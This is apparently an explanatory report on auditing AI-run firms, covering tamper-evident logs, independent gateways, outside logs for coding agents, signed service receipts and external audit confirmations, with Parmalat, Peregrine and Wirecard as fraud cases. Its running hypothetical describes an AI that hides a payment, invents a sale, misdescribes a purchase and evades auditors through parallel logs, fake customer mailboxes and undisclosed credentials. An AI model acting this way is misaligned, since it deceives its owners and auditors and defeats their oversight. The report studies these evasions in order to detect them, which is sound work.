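Better cryptography cannot reveal a payment that the AI left out of its log. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. Take the claim that a person approved every payment in March. In the first history, the AI made two payments, both with approval. In the second, it also made a third payment without approval and left it out of the log. The two logs contain the same entries, so they have the same hashes, and the firm can lodge the same checkpoints in both cases.

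An auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so "undecidable" is the only verdict that is never wrong.

The proof assumes that the audited party writes its own records, may sign them, and can omit actions but never invents them. It also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those records. When such a writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the proof assumes that the account's holder gave it. The auditor must also follow a rule that never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

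Some of these assumptions favor the firm. One is that the AI doesn't invent records, but the wholesaler's AI does. The result still holds, because a forger who can invent entries as well as omit them has more ways to deceive.

The most important premise is that the AI could have taken another forbidden action without changing any independent record the auditor reads. This is true when the auditor has only the firm's log and its checkpoints. It may be false for payments if the auditor also reads the bank's own list of them, and if it is false, the proof no longer rules out a verdict of "supported". A side agreement that the AI made in a private chat may have no independent record.

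The claim that a person approved every payment is easier to disprove than to prove. A single payment in an independent record disproves it if a complete and independent list of approvals has none for that payment, even if other records are missing. A log of 10,000 approved payments does not prove the claim, because the log may omit a payment that nobody approved.

Some proposals seem to offer completeness. IETF's *VAP Framework* (2026), a draft on recording the decisions of AI systems, aims for audit trails that are "provably complete". Mih also lists completeness among the properties of a witnessed log, but means only that nobody has removed an entry since it went in. According to the draft, such a log cannot show that the firm recorded everything or that it keeps no other log. Knowing that no entry has been removed is useful, but it is weaker than the completeness that an auditor tests.

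An auditor can look for missing entries by working out in advance what the log should contain. Brömme suggests a simple measure of coverage:

C = M / N

Here N is the number of events that an independent source leads the auditor to expect, and M is the number of those that the auditor finds. If the landlord's lease requires twelve rent payments and the log holds eleven, C is about 0.92 and the auditor knows which month to ask about. N must not come from the log itself, because a missing payment would then be left out of both numbers. Even when C is 1, the log may omit events that nobody expected, such as the wholesaler's $30,000 repair bill.

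Under Certificate Transparency, browsers are meant to refuse any certificate that is not in a public log, so an unlogged certificate would be of little use. A bank could in principle do the same for an AI-run firm by refusing any payment that arrived without proof of a log entry. The AI could still describe the payment falsely or invent sales, but it could not send money from that account without leaving an entry. The guarantee would come from the bank's refusal, and the Merkle tree would be a convenient way to show that the entry exists.

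### The case for fixing a story early

Defenders of these logs can accept all of this and still argue that the logs make fraud harder, because without them a liar could wait to see what the auditor asks and what other people reveal before revising the records. Mih's draft therefore advises firms to add each record when they produce or receive it. A firm that assembles its log at the end of the period can choose what to include, and no later check would reveal the choice.

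In Bernard Madoff's fraud, staff picked profitable trades after the fact. They could not have done this if the firm had lodged a checkpoint of its trades with outside witnesses every evening, because they would have had to record the trades before they knew which shares would rise. They could have invented favourable prices instead, but anyone could have compared those with the published ones.

If regulators had required Equity Funding to log a hash of each document on the day it was written, the files that its staff forged for the auditors would have had no matching entries on their purported dates.

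At the wholesaler, recording entries early would stop the AI from responding to low sales on 31 March by adding a $40,000 order dated the 12th. It would have to invent the order by the 12th, before it was clear whether one was needed. It would also have to write the packaging invoice before it was clear whether an auditor would contact the computing supplier. If the supplier later contradicted the invoice, the AI could not replace it with a more convincing one.

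Checkpointing the log early does little against an AI that prepares its documents in advance. The AI at the wholesaler had its order, delivery note and invoices ready from the start, so an early checkpoint would only have preserved them.

Ordinary bookkeeping also involves corrections. The AI could log the $25,000 as computing in March and add an April entry that reclassifies it as packaging, with a plausible reason. The log would keep both entries, which is better than a silent replacement, but the auditor would still have to find the correction among many genuine ones and judge the reason.

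A more calculating AI could start two logs in January under different names, one accurate and one false, and in December show the auditor whichever looked better. Each would have a full set of witness signatures. The auditor can prevent this by agreeing with the firm at the start of the year which log counts.

### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they are in use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, postponed the rules for such systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU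 safety law already covers. The original date for the stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026.

An AI that only buys stock and keeps a wholesaler's books may well fall outside the high-risk category, but one that also hires and dismisses staff is more likely to fall inside it. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. Zhao also notes that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

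The US SEC's Rule 17a-4 covers broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. It used to require them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, they may instead keep a time-stamped audit trail of changes and deletions that lets them recreate the original record. A false record in the right format satisfies this storage requirement, though it breaks other rules. The example wholesaler is not a broker-dealer, so the rule would not apply to it.

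The IETF is also working on a standard for the identity and permissions of AI agents, the AI Identity Management System. The September 2026 draft, which Zhao quotes, states that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". This requirement binds only those who choose to implement the standard and creates no legal duty. The draft's minimum contents for an audit record include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum and still not show who received the wholesaler's $25,000.

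The latest Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. It also describes an IBM framework whose logs are billed as "tamper-proof", which is a stronger claim than the cryptography justifies.

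None of these requirements would expose the wholesaler's missing payment if only the AI kept a record of it. Zhao proposes that standards require every deployment to name a second writer, such as a gateway the agent doesn't control, for each type of important action, and to compare the two records routinely.

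## Records kept by someone other than the agent

An AI that leaves a payment out of its own log can't also remove it from a log that somebody else keeps. A gateway between the AI and the outside world can keep such a log, because every request passes through it. It can cover everything the firm sends, but the firm itself may run it. Alternatively, the bank, supplier or other service that receives a request can issue a receipt, which is a signed statement of that request. This record comes from outside the firm, but the service that issues it knows only about its own dealings with the firm.

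### Gateways that an agent cannot avoid

Many companies already have an email gateway. In Zhao's worked case, the agent's signed, hash-chained log shows three emails with attachments, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The gateway's record proves that a fourth email went out, but not that the agent sent it, because a person may have used the same account. The example wholesaler would have the same problem if its AI and its human director shared a bank login.

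Approvals also need a record that the agent didn't write. In the same case, the agent logs that a user clicked in its chat window to confirm an email, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for that email. The confirmation is weak evidence because the agent's interface recorded it. The policy in Zhao's example requires a signed-in person to approve the email on the server beforehand, for a named recipient and attachment. An approval for a payment would similarly have to specify the payee and purpose, since "a $25,000 supplier payment" could be for packaging or computing.

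Checking each request need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that examines each action an agent requests and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Aegis records the full request, the decision and the result in a signed, hash-chained entry. Over 1,000 requests, the check took a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to answer. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. Its entries identify the agent that acted but often not whoever started the chain of orders, so an auditor might see that a payment agent sent $25,000 without learning which other agent had told it to.

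Making sure that nothing bypasses the gateway is harder. One solution is for the gateway to hold something the agent needs. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a gateway that must sign every request for which a service demands credentials. Each time it signs or refuses a request, the gateway records the agent, the authority it acted under, the target and the outcome. It also includes the latest hash of its log in each signed request, so every service that receives one has some evidence of the log's history. An administrator can switch the gateway off, but the signed signal it sends at regular intervals would then stop, leaving a provable gap.

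Editing a local file needs no credentials, so this gateway can record such an edit only if the agent's own software reports it, and it labels those log entries as self-reported. An AI-run firm could therefore have independent evidence of each bank payment but not of the bookkeeping entry that describes it.

### An outside log for coding agents

Hearsay (Dai et al., posted in September 2026 and later extended) is the most thorough test of a second writer. None of the sixteen agent frameworks it examined kept a record that an outsider could check, and even the best AI reader missed about half of the altered records. Dai and colleagues therefore built a record that the harness does not write.

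Their design relies on the fact that every harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings. A relay between the harness and the model copies every request and reply. A separate monitor logs every program that starts and every file that changes. These records form an outside log, which the researchers chain with hashes and a public service timestamps.

A program then compares this log with the harness's own record, much as an auditor compares a bank statement with the cash account. It treats anything missing from the record as an omission and anything found only in the record as a fabrication or a rewriting. The program needs 15 to 26 lines of rules for each record format, plus exemptions for text that a harness legitimately adds.

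The researchers began with an easy test, in which they made a harness called aider falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a claim that every test had passed. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but the comparison exposed every falsehood. An AI reader asked to say what happened quoted the invented claim as the agent's own report in all 14 runs that contained it. When asked outright whether the record was faithful, the same reader flagged all 14, but it still couldn't reliably tell records with a missing reply from honest ones.

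In the harder tests, the researchers changed one item in a finished record and checked whether the comparison found the change. The table also shows how often the comparison flagged something in a genuine record as invented or rewritten.

| Agent's model | When the researchers wrote the rules | Alterations found | Genuine records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | While working with these records | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
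| DeepSeek V4 | Before, except for some exemptions | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with the later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | Before any record existed | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | Before any record existed | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Most of the 37 false alarms in the second row had the same harmless cause. Runs often end with the output of an action, which the harness saves but never sends to the model, so the log of model traffic has no copy. The researchers had planned an exemption for this in one format and extended it to two more after seeing the records. This late change makes the lower figure of 1 in 115 hard to trust, so they fixed every rule in advance for the GPT-5.5 runs.

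Zero false alarms in 84 records is a good result, though it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. Anyone applying the method to a new kind of record would probably see something closer to the 37 at first. Bank reconciliations have the same difficulty, because an auditor has to learn which mismatches are only due to timing. In the last row, the scoring script misread one harness's files and at first found 3 of 8 omissions. The total of 52 relies on a corrected reading that found all 8.

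The comparison also found faults that nobody had planted, including the actions missing from SWE-agent's records. Of the 365 unaltered records from the study's three main sets of runs, 33 contained something that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those 33 were SWE-agent's. An auditor of an AI-run firm should therefore expect some mismatches from faulty software as well as from dishonesty.

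Giving the outside log to an AI reader helped much less than comparing the two records mechanically. The readers were asked to identify the fault that an agent had been fixing. They did so in 74% to 91% of the main runs without the log, and adding it changed those rates by about two percentage points. They also overestimated the share of their citations that had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 points. The readers might do better at using the log to find alterations, which Dai and colleagues did not ask them to do.

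### Evasion and dishonest operators

The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to add one falsehood to each of 100 records, in two rounds of 50. The original comparison caught 65 and missed 35. After the first round, the researchers repaired the comparison. The repaired version caught all 50 in the second round, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from one harness, where the original had flagged none. An AI that keeps a firm's books for years may well learn what its auditor checks, so these 35 misses could be more relevant than the two misses out of 66.

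A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in the record. The copy of the model's traffic then contains that false information too, so the two records agree. Dai and colleagues altered a harness so that it changed failed software tests into passes before either the model or the record received the result. In 11 of 14 runs, there was a failed test to alter. The monitor had logged each test's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and these codes exposed the false results in all 11 runs, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs. In a business, the harness might show the AI that a supplier had been paid when the bank had rejected the payment. Detecting this would require a copy of the bank's reply from before the harness handled it.

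The monitor can miss changes to the last output of a run. With GPT-5.5, one of the two alterations that the comparison missed changed "failed" to "passed" in that output. The model never received the output, and the comparison's rules exempted it. The exit code could expose such a change, but if the harness had altered some other detail of the output, the outside log would have had nothing to compare it with.

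Most of these results assume that the operator, who runs the outside log, is honest. A dishonest operator could rewrite that log. But the model provider may keep its own copy of every request and reply, which the operator can't change. The researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs, and each was identical to the one in the outside log. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, but all 426 matched.

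These copies could be valuable to an auditor because a third party makes them in the ordinary course of business. Dai and colleagues collected the 708 copies within 24 hours, but an auditor who arrives months later can get them only if the provider still has them. As with bank statements, the auditor should get them directly from the provider. If a firm runs a downloadable model on its own servers, there is no provider to request copies from.

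Hearsay also used tasks far removed from running a company, fourteen programming tasks that each lasted at most seven minutes. It tested whether a harness had misreported what a model said and did, whereas the wholesaler's problem is a model that misreports the business. If the AI writes a false invoice, an accurate harness will record that the AI wrote it, the outside log will match, and comparing the two will reveal nothing wrong.

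An auditor could still use the same log to expose the invoice by searching for where each document's text first appeared. Every document in the wholesaler's files either arrived from outside or came from the model. If the text of a "customer's" order first appears in the model's output, the customer did not write it. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of search on business records, but it needs only the data Hearsay's log already collects.

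### Receipts from the service that was called

A gateway usually belongs to the company that uses it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which every service that an agent calls signs a receipt with the service's own key. In most of the similar schemes that Figuera surveys, the agent's platform or a gateway run by the agent's operator holds the signing key instead.

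The agent first presents an authorisation token, a digital pass showing that it may use the service. The token also contains a public key belonging to the agent's owner, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the owner can read. The agent can't substitute a different key because the token's issuer has signed the whole token.

After carrying out or refusing the request, the service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of what it received and returned. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs the encrypted version and submits it to a public Merkle log with outside witnesses. The owner searches the log for receipts that carry a hash of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents. Everyone else can see which service signed and which token reference it used, but not what the agent did.

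A complete receipt is 467 bytes regardless of the size of the request, because it contains hashes instead of documents. On a laptop, the service took about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt, and the owner took about 0.28 milliseconds to check it. At the speed Figuera measured for batches, checking 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds. These times exclude submitting the receipt to a public log, which the service can do after it answers the agent.

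Sello assumes that the owner is separate from the agent and wants to know the truth. At an AI-run firm, the AI might hold the owner's decryption key. An auditor would then receive the receipts through the system under audit, and if the AI deleted the key, every past receipt would become unreadable. A human owner could keep the key somewhere the AI can't reach. Figuera sketches a version that also encrypts each receipt for a regulator, and the same method could presumably include an auditor.

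The search has a similar weakness, because it finds only receipts for tokens the searcher knows about. If the AI obtained a second token and didn't mention it, the auditor would find a complete and valid set of receipts for the first. The auditor therefore needs a list of the firm's tokens from whoever issues them.

### Triple-entry accounting

The idea of a shared, signed receipt is older than AI agents. *Triple Entry Accounting* (Grigg, 2005) describes it in a digital payment system with three parties, Alice, Bob and Ivan. Alice signs an instruction to pay Bob. Ivan, who runs the system, makes the transfer, puts her signed instruction in a receipt, signs the receipt and sends it to both of them. All three then hold the same record, which none of them can change without invalidating a signature. Each can still keep double-entry books. The accounting scholar Yuji Ijiri had earlier used "triple-entry"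 differently, for an extra set of entries inside one company's books.

Grigg compares this with a shop's paper receipt, which originally helped the owner check that the money from sales went into the till and had little to do with returning goods. A customer who expected a receipt made the attendant record the sale.

Grigg also describes related work by Todd Boyle, who wanted small businesses to share invoices. The seller's software sends an invoice to a shared store, which forwards it to the buyer to accept or reject. An accepted invoice replaces the provisional version in everyone's records. Under this arrangement, the wholesaler's $40,000 invoice would remain a proposal until the buyer accepted it.

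The revised version, *Triple Entry Accounting* (Grigg, 2024), argues that signed receipts would have prevented or substantially reduced frauds and failures including Madoff, Enron and FTX. This is plausible for Madoff's invented trades, which had no real trading partner to sign for them, although someone would still have had to ask for the receipts. It is less convincing for Enron. In 2005 Grigg had called some of Enron's swaps economically meaningless, but such swaps still produce genuine receipts when the partner is willing. The inflated coffee trades in CoffeeBench would have produced genuine receipts in the same way.

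Grigg also concedes that the original paper "left alone the question of defining the set of all transactions". Valid receipts show that the payments they record happened, but not that the set of receipts is complete. Ivan could supply a full list of payments made through his own system. A blockchain can provide one for payments in its own currency, and a post on the blog Financial Cryptography (2011) suggested that Bitcoin might be the first successful large-scale test of triple entry. Neither list includes a payment that Alice makes through an ordinary bank.

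### How receipts go missing

Sello has a worse form of this gap because its receipts come from many services, none of which has a complete record. If an agent acts without calling a participating service, it leaves no receipt, and the owner can't distinguish it from an agent that did nothing. Figuera calls this the protocol's most fundamental limitation. To mitigate it, a few chosen services could issue receipts at fixed intervals even when the agent hasn't called them, so that a missing receipt would suggest that someone was blocking them. But this would not help with a service that had never joined.

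A participating service can also cooperate with the agent's operator and sign a receipt for something that never happened, and the signature will be valid. The best defence is to check for receipts from other parties, since real transactions usually involve several. A genuine $40,000 delivery should also leave a receipt from a courier and, eventually, one from the bank that handles the customer's payment. This check fails if all the services involved collude.

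The company that runs the public log could withhold receipts. If it holds twenty for a token and returns ten, each of the ten will pass every check, because a Merkle proof shows only that a receipt is in the log, not that the search found them all. A search could also miss receipts by accident, because Rekor, the log that Sello's first version uses, may not support searches by token reference without extra software. An owner can get around incomplete searches by downloading the entire log, or services can send each receipt to several independent logs so that one dishonest operator can't hide it. The operator could also sign a statement that its search results are complete. Crosby and Wallach designed searches that prove no matching entry is missing, and these might serve the same purpose.

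Sello's largest practical obstacle is adoption. Figuera puts it at zero in 2026 and says services currently have no reason to join. A regulator could require receipts, customers could pay more for services that issue them, or payment systems could refuse to settle a transaction without one. The last option looks most useful at an AI-run firm, because money could not move unless somebody had recorded the transaction.

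Even if 90% of the wholesaler's suppliers issued receipts, an auditor could not conclude that the receipts would expose 90% of hidden payments. The AI chooses its suppliers and could send the payments it wants to hide to the other 10%.

### Three false records with a second writer

Suppose an independent company runs a gateway for everything that enters or leaves the wholesaler's systems, and the bank and suppliers also issue Sello receipts. The table shows what an auditor could find if everything worked.

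| False record | Evidence at the gateway | Evidence from receipts |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 payment left out | A payment instruction with no entry in the books | A receipt from the bank for the payment |
| $40,000 invented sale | No order from the customer | No receipt, which proves little |
| $25,000 of computing recorded as packaging | An order for computing, and no packaging invoice from outside | A receipt that doesn't match the packaging order |

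The payment missing from the ledger is the easiest to find, since either source gives the auditor an outside record of it. The gateway would not record it if the $30,000 had left by direct debit, where the payee asks the bank for the money and the firm sends no instruction at the time. Neither source would show it if the AI had opened an account at another bank and could use that account without going through the gateway.

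The auditor can test the sale by checking whether the gateway recorded the order. If every real order comes through the gateway, and none by phone or in person, an order in the files that the gateway didn't record must be false. But a more careful AI could open a mailbox in the customer's name and email itself an order, which the gateway would record as an incoming message, so the auditor needs outside confirmation that the customer exists. A missing receipt is even weaker evidence of a false sale, because a real customer that hasn't adopted Sello leaves no receipt either.

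Whether the auditor can tell that the packaging order was really a computing bill depends on how much detail the second writer keeps. If the gateway records only dates and amounts, its log shows the same $25,000 as the books and doesn't reveal the false entry. If it keeps the order itself, the auditor can read what the firm bought. A Sello receipt contains only a hash of the order, but the auditor can hash the packaging order in the wholesaler's files and see that it doesn't match what the supplier received. This check would fail if the real order had said only "as agreed by phone", because the AI could show the auditor that order unchanged and claim that the call was about boxes.

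### Whether an AI-run firm could be easier to audit

One argument is that an AI-run firm could be easier to audit than one run by humans, if someone other than the agent recorded every instruction the agent sent. Human managers make many decisions over the phone, in a corridor or in their heads, and these leave no record. An AI has to run a model to decide anything and send an instruction to carry it out, and someone else could copy both.

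The argument for having someone other than the agent log its traffic is partly sound. In Hearsay, copying the model's traffic added about one millisecond per call, and the log needed only slightly more storage than the records it checked, although the version built for the paper used 2.78 times as much. An auditor could search a whole year of such traffic, including the point where the AI decided how to describe the $25,000. Auditors of human-run firms get no transcript of the bookkeeper's work. A transcript from Madoff's firm would have shown staff choosing trades after prices were known. Knowing about the log might also deter misconduct, as a warning about an external audit did in CoffeeBench.

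The advantage is smaller for payments, because bank records expose a missing payment whether a human or an AI runs the firm. The extra evidence from an AI-run firm is about where documents came from and why entries were made, so it would help more with the invented sale and the misdescribed computing.

The word "every" is the weakest part of the argument. Dai and colleagues confined each of their 84 GPT-5.5 runs to a network whose only exit was the logging relay, and no connection outside it succeeded. But those agents were fixing software and had little reason to connect to anything else. An AI that runs a business has to reach banks, suppliers, customers and websites, and each of these channels needs its own log. It could also use a payment card and an email account to rent a model from another provider and do its planning there, or to hire a person to make a phone call. Zhao's proof about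 omitted actions implies that an auditor can't confirm that every payment was approved without evidence that no payment went unrecorded.

Even a perfect log of instructions would not be a complete record of the business. The business owes a refund to a customer who returns faulty goods, whether or not the AI responds. Stock can spoil in a warehouse without anyone sending a message. An auditor testing completeness has to find such debts and losses, which may not appear in records made at the boundary.

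Someone also has to interpret the log. Hearsay's comparison works because its two records should contain the same text. A conversation about a purchase and its ledger entry share little text even when both are accurate, so a program would have to judge whether they describe the same purchase, for example when the conversation is about computing and the entry is for packaging. The AI might also never state its real reason, particularly if it knows that someone is keeping a copy. The log would include customers' messages, which is a privacy reason to keep less of it. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields needed to settle the claim in question, but an auditor who wants to know who first wrote an order would need its full text.

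The firm also can't run the log itself. Hearsay's main results assume an honest operator, and an AI that administers the firm's servers would be the operator. The firm's owner could hire a separate hosting company and make sure the AI has no password there. The auditor is a poor choice because auditors are not supposed to check records they keep.

An AI-run firm built on any of the sixteen frameworks in Hearsay would start without this protection. Adding a relay would take little code, since the logging and comparison in Hearsay took about 230 lines plus the rules for each format. But the owner has to add it before the AI starts work, because an auditor who first hears of the firm in December can't reconstruct an outside log for March, and by then the model provider may have deleted its copies.

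## Confirmations from banks, customers and suppliers

An auditor who arrives too late to set up an outside log can still write to the companies and people the firm dealt with. A confirmation is a written reply from one of these counterparties, such as a bank or a customer, about a balance or a transaction. Auditors consider it strong evidence because it comes to them directly from an outsider, but they have accepted confirmations of billions of euros that did not exist.

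### From choosing a balance to judging the reply

Auditors of US public companies follow the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023). The international equivalent is ISA 505, whose Australian edition is the AUASB's *ASA 505 External Confirmations* (2021). The procedure is much the same under AS 2310 and ISA 505.

Under AS 2310, the auditor should choose what to ask about based on how the company manages its cash and the substance of its arrangements with outsiders, so a very large sum in an odd place should prompt a request. The auditor has to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies. The company's internal auditors may help only with other parts of the work.

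A positive confirmation request asks the counterparty to reply in every case. It can state the balance and ask whether the counterparty agrees, or leave a blank for the counterparty to fill in. According to ISA 505, a blank form reduces the risk that somebody agrees to a figure without checking it, but fewer people reply because it takes more effort.

A negative request asks the counterparty to reply only if it disagrees, so silence may mean that the counterparty agrees, threw the letter away or does not exist. AS 2310 therefore rules out relying on negative requests alone. ISA 505 allows it if the risk is low, the auditor has tested the company's controls, the balances are small, similar and numerous, very few disagreements are likely, and nothing suggests that recipients will ignore the letter. Ireland's audit regulator has banned negative requests for periods beginning on or after 15 December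 2024, according to CPA Ireland's *IAASA issue revised ISA (Ireland) 505*. ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit* gives one sensible use, checking whether a retail bank has understated its deposits, because a depositor whose balance is too low has a reason to complain.

AS 2310 requires the auditor to determine that each request is properly addressed and goes to somebody who knows the facts. Under ISA 505, this includes testing some or all of the addresses before sending the requests. A test against the company's own customer file proves very little, so the auditor should look up the address in a source the company doesn't control, such as the bank's website or a public company register.

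The auditor sends the request directly to the counterparty, which replies directly to the auditor. If the counterparty sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor asks the counterparty to resend it directly. If it doesn't, the auditor has to treat the request as unanswered. The warning signs in AS 2310 are replies that come from a different address, don't identify the sender, or don't include a copy of the original request or email chain. Under ISA 505, the auditor may phone the counterparty to check that it sent an emailed reply. A spoken answer alone does not count as a confirmation under either standard.

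When a reply differs from the books, the auditor has to find out why. AS 2310 says the inquiry will generally involve information from outside the company, so the managers' explanation alone usually isn't enough.

If no reply comes, the auditor asks again and then looks for other evidence. For a customer's debt, that can be a later payment that matches the invoice, a shipping document, or an order or contract. This step is weak at an AI-run firm because the AI can write some of these documents itself. At the example wholesaler, it has already written an order and a delivery note for its invented customer. A later payment is better evidence because it requires real money, but the AI could supply that too by sending the missing $30,000 to an account it controls and returning it as the customer's first instalment. The auditor should ask the bank who made the payment.

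Managers sometimes ask an auditor not to contact a particular counterparty, often because of a legal dispute. ISA 505 requires the auditor to look for evidence that the reason is genuine and to test the balance in another way. If the request is unreasonable, the auditor must tell the people who oversee the managers and consider how it affects the audit opinion.

### Electronic services and direct access to bank data

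Auditors and banks can also exchange requests and replies through an electronic confirmation service. Under AS 2310, an auditor who uses one has to understand how it prevents anyone from intercepting or altering messages, determine whether those controls work, and check whether the company could override them, for example because it owns part of the service. If the company could override them, the auditor must not use the service.

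An auditor can also view the balance on the bank's secure website instead of sending a letter. AS 2310 allows this for cash and for amounts that customers owe, as long as the auditor directly accesses information that the outside party maintains. A screenshot from the company would not qualify, and a login page reached through a link from the company should not either, because a false website is easy to build.

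This option is part of AS 2310, the US standard that applies to fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025 and replaced one more than 30 years old. The old standard expected auditors to confirm what customers owed, and AS 2310 extends this to cash. If experience suggests that customers will not reply, the auditor may instead use documents the company received from outsiders, such as orders, contracts and carriers' papers, but must record the decision. If the risk of misstatement in cash or customers' debts is significant and the auditor neither confirmed nor directly accessed the information, the auditor must tell the board's audit committee.

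That exception should not apply to an AI-run firm unless the auditor can establish that the papers in the AI's files came from outside the firm.

ISA 505 has no equivalent rule, and auditors only have to consider whether to use confirmations. While revising the standard in the 2000s, the IAASB considered requiring them in some circumstances. Some people wanted stricter rules because confirmations had proved less reliable than expected, while others doubted that they worked at all.

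### A forged letter at Parmalat

The Italian dairy group Parmalat reported that at the end of 2002 it held €3.95 billion, about $4.9 billion, in an account at Bank of America in New York. The account was supposedly in the name of Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. The SEC (2003) alleged in a complaint against Parmalat that the account did not exist and that Bonlat's auditors had certified its financial statements relying on a forged confirmation. Parmalat had by then admitted that its assets were overstated by at least that amount.

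The forged letter, dated 6 March 2003, went undetected for about nine months. Under pressure from Consob, Italy's market regulator, the auditors asked the bank again, and according to Storelli, in *Corporate Governance Failures*, a three-line fax from Bank of America exposed the fraud. Storelli dates the fax to 9 December, but *Will Parmalat become the Enron of Europe?* reports that Parmalat dated the bank's denial to 17 December. The bank's genuine reply was enough to expose the forgery without any analysis of the letter's typeface or the company's ledgers.

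### A post office box at Peregrine

Peregrine Financial Group was a US futures broker that had to keep customers' money separate from its own. Its owner, Russell Wasendorf, stole more than $215 million and forged bank statements to hide the theft. According to the CFTC (2013), the US futures regulator, Peregrine's outside auditor let the company's accounting staff prepare the confirmation request and supply the envelope. The auditor mailed the request to what seemed to be the bank's address but was a post office box Wasendorf secretly controlled. Wasendorf filled in the false balance, forged a bank employee's signature and sent the form back.

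The auditor sent the request and received the reply, so the procedure looked correct apart from the choice of address. The industry's own regulator, the National Futures Association (NFA), made a similar mistake. In *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth* (2012), Roth, who ran the NFA, told a US Senate committee that the regulator had taken the box number from a letter that appeared to come from the bank. He added that banks often use such boxes for confirmation requests, so the address did not look suspicious.

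The CFTC's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), filed against the bank, alleges that once, in May 2011, a bank employee returned an NFA form showing the correct balance of $7.1 million and gave Wasendorf a copy. Wasendorf changed the figure to $218,650,550 and sent that version to the NFA. An auditor who receives two replies about the same account should call the bank, whichever reply looks more official.

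The fraud ended when the NFA changed how it confirmed bank balances. In June 2012 it told Peregrine that it was moving to a web-based confirmation service, which the firm had to authorise. Wasendorf authorised it on 8 July. The next day he attempted suicide and left a note admitting the fraud. The NFA had Peregrine's staff go to the bank and put the bank's manager on a conference call. The account held about $5 million, whereas Peregrine had reported about $380 million in customer money, just over half of it at that bank.

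### A false trustee at Wirecard

The German payments company Wirecard said that trustees held large sums for it in escrow accounts. One supposed trustee was Citadelle, a small corporate services company in Singapore. In February 2016, Wirecard's auditor, EY, asked Citadelle to confirm the balances. Citadelle held none of the money, but in March one of its directors emailed EY three letters using wording supplied by Wirecard's chief operating officer, Jan Marsalek, according to *2 men convicted of falsifying accounts linked to collapsed payments company Wirecard* (Alkhatib, 2025).

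Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) reports a total of 13 letters, issued between 2016 and 2018, for more than €1.1 billion. A court sentenced the director to 10 years in prison and a businessman who had instigated five of the letters to six and a half years. Both said they would appeal.

Checking the address or the signature would not have helped, because Citadelle was a real company and its director did write the letters. EY could have asked Citadelle which bank held the money and then confirmed the balance with that bank. A trustee's letter is only the trustee's claim about the money, but the bank's ledger would have to show the balance if the money existed.

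A mismatch might also have exposed the problem. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that an early reply from Citadelle did not match the books. Wirecard's side said that the reply covered only "direct cash" and that another confirmation would follow. Citadelle confirmed €150 million the same day.

By 2020 the money was supposedly in two banks in the Philippines. Banking Day's *KPMG stymied in Wirecard investigation* reports that a special investigation by the audit firm KPMG could not get bank confirmations for the earlier trust accounts. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) lists balance confirmations from the company's partners and trustees among the documents it had provided. In June, both banks told EY that the account numbers did not match any of their accounts, according to Philstar (2020).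 This left €1.9 billion missing. Inquirer Business' *Wirecard scandal* reports that one of the banks said a document about the account carried forged signatures of its officers.

The German audit regulator later fined the audit firm €500,000 and individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 (APAS, 2023). A Munich court is due to give its verdict on Wirecard's former chief executive and two co-defendants on 14 January 2027 (Heute, *Vor Wirecard-Urteil*, 2026).

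### Sample size and false replies

Few auditors write to every customer. Suppose that a company lists 400 customers, five of them invented, and the auditor picks 40 at random. An invented customer escapes if it falls among the 360 that the auditor doesn't pick. Taking the five in turn,

chance of picking none = (360/400) × (359/399) × (358/398) × (357/397) × (356/396) ≈ 0.59

The auditor therefore has a 41% chance of writing to at least one invented customer. Raising this to 95% would take 180 requests, which is why auditors usually add the largest balances to a random sample. A forger can respond by spreading the false sales over many small customers, but a random sample is then more likely to include one of them. If 20 of the 400 customers were invented instead of five, 40 requests would have about an 88% chance of reaching at least one.

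An auditor who selects an invented customer for confirmation may still fail to detect it, because the forger may produce a convincing reply. Suppose the forger succeeds nine times out of ten, independently each time.

| Requests sent to 400 customers | Chance of picking at least one of five invented customers | Chance that at least one of them fails to send a convincing reply |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 5% |
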